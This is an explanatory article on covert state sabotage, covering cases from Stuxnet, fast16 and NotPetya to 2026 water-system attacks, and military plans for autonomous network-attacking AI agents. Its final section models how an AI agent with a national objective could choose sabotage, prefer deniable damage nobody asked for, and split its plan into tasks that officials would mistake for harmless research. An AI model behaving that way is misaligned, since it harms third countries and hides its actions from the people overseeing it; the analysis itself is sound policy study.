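# Covert sabotage between states and AI systems that serve one nation's goals

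## What covert sabotage is, and what a national AI system would be

Covert sabotage is damage that one government does to another country's machines, networks or organisations from the inside, while hiding or refusing to admit its role. Governments have used human agents, explosives and faulty components, and more recently malicious software such as Stuxnet, which attacked the centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Artificial intelligence adds a new kind of operator, because some AI systems can now carry out a long task by themselves, including breaking into a computer network. In 2026 the US Army was looking for systems that could break into its adversaries' networks in this way.

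A national AI system is one that a government runs or directs and whose objective is that country's advantage. The term covers anything from a chatbot used by an intelligence officer to a system with standing orders to keep its country ahead of every rival. How much changes when such a system takes part in sabotage depends on the kind of system and on what counts as sabotage.

### Sabotage and its neighbours

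People use the word "sabotage" for arson, cable-cutting, the hacking of power stations and stalling by civil servants. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) compares cases from military history, intelligence studies, cybersecurity, labour relations and public administration to find what they share. It defines sabotage as "the weaponization of friction to degrade the performance of systems from within".

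Friction here means the ordinary trouble that every organisation has, such as failed parts, missing files and quarrels between colleagues. Organisations can normally manage it, but a saboteur adds to it until output and morale drop. The resulting suspicion can do more harm than the initial damage. "From within" distinguishes sabotage from diplomacy, threats and invasion, which press on a state from outside. A saboteur first gets inside the system, through a recruited insider, a doctored component or stolen network access, and the damage starts there.

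Their leading example is the pager attack. In September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded, killing at least twelve people and injuring thousands. Hezbollah's members switched to walkie-talkies, which exploded the next day near crowds at the funerals. Rovner and colleagues see little question that Israel was responsible. Hezbollah had gone back to an obsolete technology because it feared hacking and eavesdropping, and since few suppliers still sold such devices, the supply chain was an easy place to interfere. Commentators called the attack a cyber-attack, a targeted killing or an act of war. Rovner and colleagues call it sabotage because of what the many small explosions did together: they wrecked Hezbollah's communications, made its people distrust their own equipment and left them badly organised when Israel invaded soon afterwards. (The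 definition deliberately leaves the level of violence open, so it cannot settle whether the attack was lawful.)

US law defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government's role being apparent or acknowledged, as *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) explains for the US Congress. Because this definition depends on hiding the sponsor, it would cover secret payments to a newspaper as well as a bombing. Sabotage is defined by what the act does to the target, and its sponsor may even want the credit. In February 2025, for example, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave Donald Trump a golden pager, a reference to Israel's 2024 attack on Hezbollah with exploding pagers. Covert sabotage is an act that meets both definitions.

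Subversion also works from inside, but it aims to steer the target rather than make it work worse, as sabotage does. In an election, wrecking the count so that nobody trusts the result is sabotage, while manipulating the process so that a preferred candidate wins is subversion. Disinformation is subversion if its sponsor wants people to believe something in particular, and sabotage if the sponsor just wants to make information less reliable. Rovner and colleagues concede that long campaigns between rivals usually mix the two.

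Espionage and sabotage both start with a hidden entry. A spy then wants to stay undetected and keep collecting information, while sabotage breaks something and so puts the access at risk. The preparation can look identical, because a saboteur needs to learn how the target works before damaging it. A defender who finds an intruder early often can't tell which one was planned.

A saboteur, unlike an attacker in open war, usually can't win against a defender who knows what is happening, because the defender changes procedures before the damage accumulates. Sabotage is still common in war, where it tends to matter most as support for other efforts. In work published in October 2025, Rovner and colleagues think sabotage faces a general limit: an operation small enough to deny is usually too small to make a government change course, and one large enough to do that is likely to be discovered early.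 They also expect new technology to leave sabotage's role largely unchanged, and they point out that weapons relying on AI have their own failures because AI behaves unpredictably. Much of the later argument depends on whether AI agents weaken this limit, for instance by making a very large number of small operations easy to carry out.

### What stays hidden

A covert operation hides its sponsor, though anyone may see the effects, while a clandestine operation hides the activity itself (NDU Press, 2019). Sabotage usually needs to be clandestine at first and then covert. The intrusion has to be hidden or the defender will stop it. Once the damage occurs, the defender can at least see that something has gone wrong, and only the sponsor's identity can stay secret.

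Congress excluded "traditional military activities" from its legal definition of covert action. According to DeVine, the armed forces can carry out these activities in secret as part of a current or expected conflict in which the overall US role is public. A hidden Army hacking operation may therefore fall outside the legal definition even though its victim does not know who was behind it. The plain sense of "covert", that the sponsor is hidden or does not admit its role, is more useful for comparing countries.

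The victim of an operation may never notice it, may notice it without tracing it, or may trace it to a state that denies responsibility. Operations that nobody ever notices don't enter the public record. The SolarWinds intrusion is a near example, as one of Russia's more sophisticated covert activities that took months to detect (de Buchet, 2025, *Crisis of Secrecy*), although its purpose was spying rather than sabotage.

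A breach that became public in November 2026 shows the second situation. Someone broke into an unclassified system on which analysts at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence studied publicly available information. International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) relays a report that the intruders probably used an AI-driven hacking tool written by a Chinese engineer, but their identity remained unclear. The tool is open-source, so its origin says little about who used it. (This too was an intrusion; nobody has reported sabotage.)

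The standard example of an operation that was traced and denied is Crimea in 2014. Vladimir Putin insisted that the armed men who appeared there were local self-defence units. They were Russian soldiers, as he admitted a year later, and hardly anyone abroad had believed him. Scholars call this implausible deniability. De Buchet argues that the denial was still useful because it helped to avert a military confrontation with NATO. It is hard to establish how much of NATO's restraint came from the denial, but the case shows that a government may gain something from a denial that few people believe.

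There may also have been no operation at all, since friction occurs without sabotage. After a 2016 train derailment in India killed 151 people, the railway minister alluded to sabotage and the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed from Pakistan. Forensic reports ruled out explosives as the cause of the fractured track, and investigators filed no charges. Rovner and colleagues cite the case to show how hard it is to tell foreign sabotage from domestic failure, and how convenient it can be for a government to blame foreign sabotage.

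### AI agents and their goals

An AI model is a program, usually one that has learned from data, that takes an input and produces an output such as a prediction, a paragraph or a piece of code. An AI agent is a model equipped to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how a user gives an agent a goal, often in ordinary language, and developers give the model tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The code that connects the model to its tools is called scaffolding. In a typical design, the model proposes an action, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. This loop runs until the task is done or someone stops it.

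*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents similarly, but adds that they can hand parts of a task to other agents and that they work "with little to no human oversight". The oversight clause fits military practice poorly, because military agents may take many steps under close supervision. It is clearer to treat oversight separately and to reserve "agent" for a model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps.

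"Goal-directed" also needs care, because it is easy to confuse with "capable". Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. They turn this into a ratio:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^*}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

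Here $R$ is the score on the task, and $\mathbb{E}$ marks an average over many attempts. The agent's actual behaviour is $\pi$, random behaviour is $\pi_0$, and $\pi_c^*$ is the best possible behaviour for an agent with the same abilities, $c$. Suppose random behaviour would score 10 points, full use of the agent's abilities would score 18, and the agent scores 14. Its goal-directedness is then (14 − 10)/(18 − 10), or 0.5. A weak agent that uses its abilities fully has a goal-directedness of 1, which is higher than that of a strong agent that doesn't, even if the strong agent scores more points on the task.

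In one test of goal-directedness, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong readings. A goal-directed model measures each block repeatedly before choosing. A less goal-directed model can do this but takes only one or two readings. The definition doesn't require the model to want anything or to be aware of a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. When a mouse runs through a maze towards some cheese, its goal could be to eat that piece, to eat any cheese, or to not be hungry. Its path fits all three, so an observer has to pick one before measuring anything. They add that the mathematics soon becomes intractable with two mice, when each one's best move depends on the other's.

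Both objections apply more strongly to national objectives than to narrow tasks. Success is easy to define for "disable this server", but "keep our country ahead" has no agreed score because it doesn't specify what to be ahead in, by which date, or whether a rival's misfortune counts as progress. Rivals also react. An observer could therefore watch such a system for a long time and still be unsure which objective it was serving.

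### Three degrees of delegation

Delegating work to an AI system also gives it some authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a range from simple errands to fully autonomous agents that can pursue any number of sub-goals without checks or permissions. For a national AI system, it helps to distinguish three points on that range, based on which decisions people still make.

In the first case, the system is a tool that officers use. An officer asks for a translation, a summary or some code, and then decides what to do with it. Governments describe this use openly. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in September 2026 that the agency was already giving officers advanced AI models, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency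 and the Defense Intelligence Agency are also reorganising to adopt AI quickly.

At the second level, the system is an agent with one operation to carry out. People choose the target and the purpose, and the agent works out how to do it. The US Army has moved part of the way toward this in its daily work. Since April 2026, its Cyber Command has been building what its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, calls an agent workforce. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes him as saying the agents are for missions to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network". Each agent has the same work role as a human. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026), and Eubank said in October that for now all the work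 has a human in the loop.

The same command's plans go further. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026), Biddle obtained documents on ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme to build agents that move through an adversary's systems by themselves and "neutralize" targets. *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Help Net Security, 2026), which summarises Biddle's report and the programme's public pages, defines neutralising as disabling a target temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. Operators can set what the agent attacks and where. The agent should then work "with minimal human oversight", copy itself to other devices on the network, send back as little as possible and erase itself, ideally before the victim notices.

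This fits Rovner and colleagues' definition of sabotage, since the entry would be clandestine and the design would leave investigators little to trace. It is still a plan, and nobody outside the programme is known to have seen a working tool. Eubank's assurance about present work neither contradicts nor limits the plan.

At the third, the system is an agent with a lasting objective, such as "keep our country ahead", and no target list or end date. In ECHOTRIBBLE someone has already decided that there will be an attack, whereas this system would itself judge whether its objective called for one, on whom and when, or whether research, trade or persuasion would serve better.

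The Army documents, as reported, and the public remarks of Eubank and Ellis do not describe such a system. A short search of American news about military cyber operations and the CIA found no public evidence of one either, but it did not cover other countries. The closest known project is probably the Pentagon's Agent Network, announced in January 2026 to develop agents for battle management and decision support. Help Net Security describes its scope as running "from campaign planning" to the strike itself. Planning a campaign is a longer task than disabling a server, but the agents, as described, would still support people's decisions about a particular conflict.

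Public silence is weak evidence here because of the reporting rules. The US military must brief the congressional defence committees every quarter on its offensive cyber operations, including clandestine ones. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that such a summary cannot reveal the authorisation of any particular autonomous deployment, because the law requires an account of the quarter, not of each operation. Covert action by intelligence agencies faces a stricter rule: the president generally has to describe each action to the intelligence committees beforehand. Even that rule depends on a person having chosen an activity that can be described, so it is not obvious what the president would report about a system that had not yet chosen one.

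### From objective to response

A covert operation has five stages: objective, operation, concealment, attribution and response. Someone decides what the national advantage is. A person or a system then turns that objective into a specific act against a specific target, and hides the act, the sponsor or both. The victim tries to establish who did it and which state, if any, was behind them, then decides how to respond. Rovner and colleagues note that, instead of accusing or retaliating, a victim may prefer to let the saboteur's denial stand, which gives it time to rebuild defences quietly and avoids public pressure to strike back.

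These systems differ in how much of an operation officers delegate to them. With a tool, officers make every decision. An agent of the ECHOTRIBBLE type would run the operation and handle much of the concealment. An agent with a lasting objective would also choose the operation, so an investigator could correctly trace an attack to a government's system and still not know whether anyone in that government had decided on it.

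## How states have sabotaged one another through computers

States had been sabotaging one another through computers for about twenty years before AI agents could do the work. Their operations range from malware that falsified a few numbers in a physics program to an outbreak of fake ransomware that cost companies billions of dollars. Several of the best-known operations did little measurable harm, and nobody knows what effect the subtlest had.

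### fast16: wrong answers in a weapons simulation

fast16 is malicious software that someone built in 2005 to make engineers' simulations give wrong answers. The public first learned of it in April 2026, when the security company SentinelOne published an analysis. The main files carry creation dates of July and August 2005, The Hacker News reports. Somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, in October 2016 or October 2017 (accounts differ). It sat there unnoticed until Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne came across it in 2019. Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, reports that he spent years failing to work out what it did. He and an independent researcher, Vitaly Kamluk, finally managed it with the help of AI.

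They found that fast16 tampered with high-precision calculations, but they could only guess which ones. *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, from the security blog Reversemode, then showed that the code left some values alone, reduced others linearly and held the rest at a fixed minimum. The blog's best guess was that the victims were testing a material's strength and would go on to build something that broke. It also published a constant from the code, 19.0, whose unit it could not determine. The number makes sense in light of what came next, because uranium has a density of about 19 grams per cubic centimetre at normal pressure.

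In May 2026 Symantec's *Fast16* identified the calculations that the malware targeted. It altered LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two commercial programs that engineers use to simulate car crashes, explosions and other violent events. The malware changed results only when the user was simulating high explosives with one of a few standard models, a certain quantity in the simulation had reached five times its starting value, and the density of the simulated material had passed 30 g/cm³. Uranium gets that dense only under the shock of an implosion, in which explosives packed around a uranium core squeeze it until a chain reaction can start.

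Once the conditions held, fast16 lowered the pressure that the program calculated inside the material. It had three methods for doing this. In one of them, designed for LS-DYNA, the reduction grew with the density ρ, and on Symantec's description the program reported this fraction of the true value:

$$f(\rho) = 1 - 0.99 \times \frac{\rho - 30}{60 - 30}$$

At 30 g/cm³ the fraction is 1, so the reading is correct. The fraction falls to about 0.9 at 33 g/cm³ and would be 0.01 at 60, though a simulation never had to reach that density. Because the fraction falls gradually at first, the engineers' graphs would show no sudden jump.

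It is less clear how the engineers would have interpreted those graphs. Zetter, who interviewed Symantec's researchers and the physicist David Albright, describes a simulated bomb that seemed to fail because the pressure in the core looked too low for a chain reaction, although the real figures were fine. But when Symantec's researchers ran a tampered simulation up to 33 g/cm³, the material compressed more than it should have, presumably because a core with less pressure is easier to compress. Their written analysis leaves open whether the victims saw false failures, false successes or just odd numbers.

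The victims may have noticed that something was wrong. fast16's 101 patching rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the two programs, and its developers seem to have added support for an older build after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers blamed the software and went back to an earlier version, and that the saboteurs then added support for that version. If so, somebody was regularly telling the saboteurs which version the engineers were using.

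Albright thinks the target was Iran's nuclear weapons programme, because of the timing, the access the builders needed and the focus on uranium, but he cannot rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. In 2007, however, US intelligence concluded that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before fast16 was compiled. Israeli and German agencies have long insisted that the work resumed in 2005. Albright also thinks it resumed, on a much smaller scale and with computer simulations in place of physical tests. If he is right, simulations made up nearly all of the programme and would have been an excellent target.

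The American origin of fast16 is an inference, based mainly on its appearance in a list of driver names (a driver is a low-level component of an operating system). A group called the Shadow Brokers published the list in 2017, along with hacking tools it had apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). SentinelOne describes the entries as "deconfliction signatures", which would have helped NSA operators avoid conflicts with other operations on the same computer. So the NSA probably knew about fast16, but that would be just as true if an ally had built it. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, thinks it is probably American, while SecurityWeek says only that the United States may have developed it. Zetter's candidates include Israel and other allies, and Symantec names no sponsor.

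Nobody has published evidence of how long fast16 ran, or whether it delayed anything. The date of its first use is also uncertain. SecurityWeek dates an attack to 2005, but Zetter says the date is unknown.

### Why a false result can do more than breakage

The owner of a broken machine can see that it needs replacing, but a false result leads the owner to fix something that works. Engineers who believed the numbers fast16 falsified might have revised their equations or added explosive to squeeze the core harder, changes that Albright points out could have created new problems. When they reran the simulation to check their changes, the malware would have falsified those results too.

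Repeating a calculation on another computer is the obvious way to catch an error, so fast16 copied itself across the local network to make every machine in the building give the same wrong answer. Its builders also confined it to that network, which kept it away from outside researchers. Symantec's Vikram Thakur told Zetter that people in 2005 still mostly trusted their computers. An engineer with a strange result would have suspected the physics, the software vendor or a colleague.

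Suspicion of colleagues can be a large part of the damage. Albright expects that fast16 wasted time and resources and lowered the programme's morale, and Zetter adds that people trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist may well turn on one another. That is one reason why, as Rovner and colleagues note, sabotage can do long-term damage with few resources.

Falsification is difficult, though, because the change must be large enough to matter but small enough to escape notice. Albright thinks engineers would have accepted pressures that were 1 to 5 per cent too low. The formula above gives an error of 5 per cent at about 31.5 g/cm³ and 10 per cent at 33, so an expert had a fair chance of noticing. Symantec also notes that falsifying one output but not the related ones produces inconsistencies. The saboteur must understand the victim's work nearly as well as the victim does, and Thakur called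 the expertise and human effort behind fast16 "massive".

SentinelOne suggested in April that errors of this kind might even contribute to catastrophic physical damage. Albright doubts they would have in this case. He thinks the engineers would have seen that their results were bad and got stuck long before anyone built a device from them.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges at Natanz, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal operation. An early version closed valves, and later versions changed the centrifuges' speed.

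The fast16 and Stuxnet operations overlapped. According to Zetter's chronology, Stuxnet's operators registered its control servers in November 2005, within three months of the date on fast16's main file. They ran a successful test in the United States in early 2006, after which President George W. Bush authorised the operation, and a Dutch mole installed the software at Natanz in autumn 2007. It stayed hidden for three years, until it spread to computers outside the plant and made them crash. The Hacker News dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, which is correct only when counting from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010.

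The Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright runs, estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of Natanz's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Rovner and colleagues point out that Iran's total production of enriched uranium still rose during the attack. It could rise because Iran replaced broken machines and kept the others running. Nobody knows how much more Iran would have produced without Stuxnet. On Zetter's account, the operation aimed only to do small amounts of damage that engineers couldn't explain, and so to buy time for negotiations. Stuxnet's discovery then did further harm, because it gave Iranian engineers reason to suspect sabotage behind every glitch.

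Researchers and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. The evidence for this attribution is much better than for fast16, because people with knowledge of the Stuxnet operation have described it to reporters. Neither government has officially acknowledged it.

### Ukraine's electricity grid, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company watched a cursor move across the screen by itself and open circuit breakers. Intruders had taken over the controls of three regional distributors, and about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. Lee, Assante and Conway, who analysed the attack for the electricity industry in 2016, found that the intruders had probably entered more than six months earlier and had used the time to learn how each company ran its network. The intruders also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with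 fake calls so that customers could not report the outage. Engineers restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

A year later, on 17 December 2016, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time they struck a single transmission substation, higher up in the grid, with malware that could operate the equipment automatically. The malware also tried to disable the relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents, but a programming mistake made this fail. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers meant the blackout only as a first step, and that they wanted engineers to damage the unprotected grid by hurrying to restore power by hand. Slowik inferred this from the code and the attackers have not confirmed it, but it explains features of the malware that would make little sense if the goal was a one-hour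 blackout.

Ukraine blamed Russia almost at once, and in October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the two grid attacks and NotPetya. The charges name individuals and their unit, which makes this one of the firmest attributions of computer sabotage to a state. None of the six has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence, and Russia denies involvement.

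### NotPetya

According to the US indictment, the same GRU unit released NotPetya on 27 June 2017. The malware entered through M.E.Doc, a program that a large share of Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. The attackers had broken into the developer's systems and put a backdoor into the program's updates, starting about ten weeks before the attack. NotPetya looked like ransomware, with locked files and a demand for payment, but paying was useless because the malware had scrambled the data irreversibly. The disguise made a state attack look like ordinary crime, though researchers saw through it within days.

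NotPetya shut down banks, ministries and hospitals in Ukraine, then spread through the internal networks of multinational companies that had offices there. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild almost its entire computer system and lost up to $300 million. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Some of the victims were Russian, including the state oil company Rosneft.

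The 2017 NotPetya attack is the costliest act of computer sabotage on record. It is unclear what Russia gained from it. Ukraine's economy suffered, but its government did not change its policy towards Russia, and much of the damage was to companies in countries that Russia had no evident reason to attack at the time. The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and the United States imposed sanctions the following month.

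### A British generator and American water systems, 2026

In July 2026 a cyberattack shut down a British power plant for four days. The Telegraph first reported the attack in August, and its sources blamed hackers linked to Iran. At the time of the attack, the United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since February, and Britain was letting US forces use its bases for what it called defensive missions in that war.

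The plant was tiny, "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity" according to a government source quoted in Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*, and far below the size at which a generator must legally report a cyber incident. The Irish Times reports that the government said the wider energy system was never at risk. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" without naming the plant, and the official statements in the press do not name a culprit. Nobody has said publicly how the attackers got in. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, quotes a former adviser to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, who notes that the four days could be a quick recovery from a serious attack or a slow recovery from a minor one.

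The motive is also unclear. Ynet, citing the Telegraph, reports that the hackers may have wanted to show they could do it. Such a demonstration works only if the victim can guess who is behind it.

The American attacks were much wider. On 26 and 27 July someone disrupted more than 30 water and wastewater facilities in Minnesota at about the same time. Some towns asked residents to use less water because stored supplies were limited, and others began running their equipment by hand, according to The National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026). The town of Braham's supply was interrupted for about two hours, according to *Hệ thống cấp nước tại bang Mỹ bị gián đoạn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô that draws on US media. By early August, CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) reported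 attacks in at least a dozen states, citing unnamed sources. Some places had flooding or low pressure, and some authorities told residents to boil their water. Officials said on 1 August that water supplies remained safe.

The public case against Iran grew over the following months but never became conclusive. Ynet's *Iran suspected in cyberattack on US water systems* (2026) reports that at the start of August officials were still warning that nobody had made a definitive attribution. The security company Tenable said the technique fitted CyberAv3ngers, a group that Washington says Iran directs. By 18 August, *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) was calling the attacks Iranian and "months in the making". UA.News' *US Homeland Security Secretary says Iran carried out cyberattacks on infrastructure* reports that in November the secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told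 Congress in written testimony that Iranian government hackers and pro-Iran criminals had targeted US infrastructure, including water and energy, since the war began. He described the resulting disruptions as mostly limited and local, and linked them to poorly protected industrial controls. As reported, his testimony was about Iranian activity in general and made no finding about who attacked Minnesota.

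At the time of that hearing, other outages in the news had caused much larger and more visible disruption than the suspected Iranian hackers had. A failure in the air traffic control system had suspended departures across the United States, and several major banks had lost online services. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed these outages to maintenance and technical changes rather than an attack.

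### The subversive trilemma

Lennart Maschmeyer offered an explanation for such modest results in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Cyber operations depend on machines that belong to somebody else. An attacker has to find a way in, learn how the system works and make it do something its owner doesn't want, all without the owner noticing. Maschmeyer argues that this sets three qualities against one another:

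- Speed is how quickly the attacker gets from the start of preparations to an effect.
- Intensity is how severe the effect is and how many systems it reaches.
- Control is how far the attacker decides what happens, which includes staying hidden and sparing bystanders.

Improving the speed, severity or control of a cyber operation tends to weaken the other two. An attacker in a hurry learns less about the target, and so does less damage or makes more mistakes. Severe damage usually requires access to better-protected and less familiar equipment, which takes longer to study and may behave in unexpected ways. Control requires careful testing and a narrow choice of targets, which slow the operation and limit its reach. Maschmeyer tested this trilemma on five Russian operations against Ukraine, using interviews, leaked documents and forensic evidence, and found that it had limited the strategic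 value of all five. Rovner and colleagues, including Maschmeyer, have since argued that sabotage faces the same trilemma.

| Case | Preparation | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | Apparently years, with changes for each software build | Unknown | High: narrow trigger, confined to one network |
| Stuxnet | About two years before installation | Damaged centrifuges, but no fall in uranium output | High until it spread beyond Natanz |
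| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | More than six months | Hours without power in three regions | High |
| Ukraine's grid, 2016 | Months, with purpose-built malware | About an hour in part of Kyiv | Low, if the relay attack was the aim |
| NotPetya | About ten weeks from the first doctored update | Billions of dollars of damage | Very low |
| US water systems, 2026 | Months, on Musheno's account | Limited disruption in many towns | Unknown |

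The pattern fits the Ukrainian cases well. The 2015 attackers worked slowly, kept control and caused a blackout that engineers reversed within hours. In 2016 they attempted a more destructive attack and lost control of the outcome. NotPetya spread quickly and on an enormous scale, and it also hit Russia's own oil company. But Maschmeyer used these same cases as evidence, so they can't count as an independent test of the pattern.

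fast16 and the 2026 attacks came to light after he wrote, which makes them more useful. fast16 looks like a very patient operation with very tight control, so the trilemma predicts a limited effect. That could be right, but nobody has measured the effect. The British case cannot test the theory at all while the method and the preparation time are secret.

The water attacks are the most interesting because they bear on whether many small operations can add up to a big one. Attackers reached dozens of utilities within days, which suggests that attacking many targets can be easy when defences are weak. The combined effect was still only local inconvenience, and hitting so many targets exposed the sabotage. A pump failure in one Minnesota town could pass for a fault, but 30 at once brought in the FBI and turned suspicion towards Iran within days. The attackers may not have minded this if they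 wanted to alarm Americans.

One weakness of the trilemma is that its terms have no units. It is hard to compare ten weeks of preparation with two years when the targets are so different, or to say whether an hour without power in Kyiv is more intense than a few hundred ruined centrifuges. Because the trilemma also describes only what "tends to" happen, a single case can hardly refute it. It is more useful as a list of trade-offs to look for than as a law.

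Part of the slowness in these cases came from skilled labour, such as studying a network, writing software for one particular machine and adapting it when the victim updated. An AI agent that did this work faster would relax the trade-off between speed and intensity. It might not improve control, because the 2016 malware and NotPetya both went wrong in systems that their makers did not own and could not fully test.

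### What sabotage achieves

Rovner and colleagues think sabotage accomplishes little alone and works mainly in support of other policies. A determined government can replace faulty parts, find new suppliers and wait. They cite Russia's recent sabotage in Europe as an example of deniable operations too small to change a government's course. It has not noticeably reduced Western support for Ukraine, and the harm from fires and cut cables is trivial next to what the war itself costs.

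The best evidence Rovner and colleagues offer is Iran, where Stuxnet did not stop enrichment. Sanctions and diplomatic incentives led to the 2015 agreement, in which Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium. Sabotage may have helped a little, if it convinced Iran's leaders that cheating on a deal would fail. Rovner and colleagues argue that computers have not made sabotage more powerful, pointing out that saboteurs used explosives when they struck Natanz again in 2021, and that most of the recent sabotage in Europe has been physical, such as arson or dragging an anchor across a cable.

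The pager attack on Hezbollah fits the argument quite well, even though it did so much damage in two days. The damage mattered mainly because an Israeli invasion followed.

Rovner and colleagues raise a harder case for their own argument, the Allied campaign against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment at Vemork in Norway that produced heavy water, which German physicists wanted for a reactor. A year later saboteurs sank the ferry carrying much of the remaining stock to Germany. Rovner and colleagues think the sabotage helped keep the bomb from Hitler, who might otherwise have gambled on using it late in the war. If that is right, a few small teams helped deny an enemy a decisive weapon, which is far more than friction usually achieves. There is reason to doubt it, because American bombers also attacked the plant, and the German army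 had already concluded in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. Many historians therefore think the programme would have failed anyway.

The more general problem is that the evidence covers only operations that somebody discovered. The survey by Rovner and colleagues could not include fast16, which was known only to a small circle until six months after the survey came out. From the outside, a weapons programme delayed by unnoticed sabotage looks like a badly run one. Documents that Israel obtained from Iran in 2018 show that the weapons engineers were already struggling with design problems and gaps in their knowledge before 2003, and Albright thinks those problems probably continued while fast16 was active. Any delay the malware caused would be very hard to separate from the delay they would have had anyway.

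## How a national objective can lead an AI system to plan covert harm

An AI system told by a government to advance the country's interests can arrive at sabotage through ordinary planning, even if the government never asked it to harm anyone. This can happen without any hostility towards the rival country or any fault in the system's programming. Whether it happens largely depends on how the system measures the country's interests and how much harm it predicts the country would suffer if the operation were exposed.

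### From an instruction to a plan

Suppose a government gives an agent a standing order to keep the country ahead in making batteries, and one foreign rival is close behind. The agent, or the officials who set it up, must first replace this vague order with something measurable, such as the gap between the two countries' yearly output. The agent then looks for ways to widen the gap. Many are harmless, such as research grants or long-term contracts for lithium, but shutting down the rival's largest factory for a month would also widen it.

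Next the agent compares how much time and money each option would take. Building a new factory at home may take three years and billions of dollars, while planting a hidden fault in the rival's production software may take a few months and very little money. An open attack would bring sanctions or worse, which would hurt the country's own industry, so the agent has a reason to prefer damage that looks like an accident, even though nobody asked for concealment. Finally the agent divides the plan into tasks, such as finding out who supplies the rival's factories. An official who saw only those tasks could mistake them for market research.

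A human planner could take every one of these steps, but when an AI agent takes them, the decision to sabotage follows from the choice of a measure, which may have seemed like a technical detail to whoever chose it.

### Own welfare and the lead over rivals

Scholars of international relations distinguish absolute gains, which are improvements in a country's own position, from relative gains, which are improvements compared with another country. A national objective can use either measure:

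$$U_{\text{absolute}} = W_{\text{own}} \qquad\qquad U_{\text{relative}} = W_{\text{own}} - \lambda W_{\text{rival}}$$

Here $W$ is a country's welfare on a common scale, and $\lambda$ is the weight that the objective puts on the rival's position. If $\lambda$ is 1, the relative objective is the country's lead over its rival. The invented numbers below show how far the two objectives can diverge.

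| Action | Effect on own country | Effect on rival | Change in own welfare | Change in lead ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade agreement | +5 | +8 | +5 | −3 |
| Sabotage | −1 | −4 | −1 | +3 |

An agent that maximises its own country's welfare signs the trade agreement and leaves the rival alone. If it instead maximises its country's lead over the rival, it refuses the agreement and commits the sabotage, because only this objective makes the rival's loss valuable in itself. Its country then ends up 6 points worse off than it could have been.

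The weight on the rival's position doesn't have to be large for an agent to choose sabotage. In this example, the agent benefits from sabotage once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25, and it benefits from the trade agreement until $\lambda$ reaches 0.625. An agent with a weight between those two values would sign the agreement and also sabotage its trading partner.

Sabotage can still be a useful means to an absolute objective. The clearest case is when a rival is building something it could use against the country, as Iran's enemies believed about its nuclear programme. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1991 that a state can care only about its own gains and still worry about a rival's gains if the rival could later use them to attack it. Sabotage can also serve a country's own welfare when both sides want something they cannot share, such as a single mineral deposit, or when delaying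 the rival improves the country's position in negotiations.

These reasons can disappear, though. If an inspection agreement reliably stopped a rival's weapons programme, an agent with an absolute objective would gain nothing by sabotaging that programme. An agent that maximises its country's lead would still gain from the rival's next loss, and if it measures that lead against all other countries, it would treat its country's allies as rivals too.

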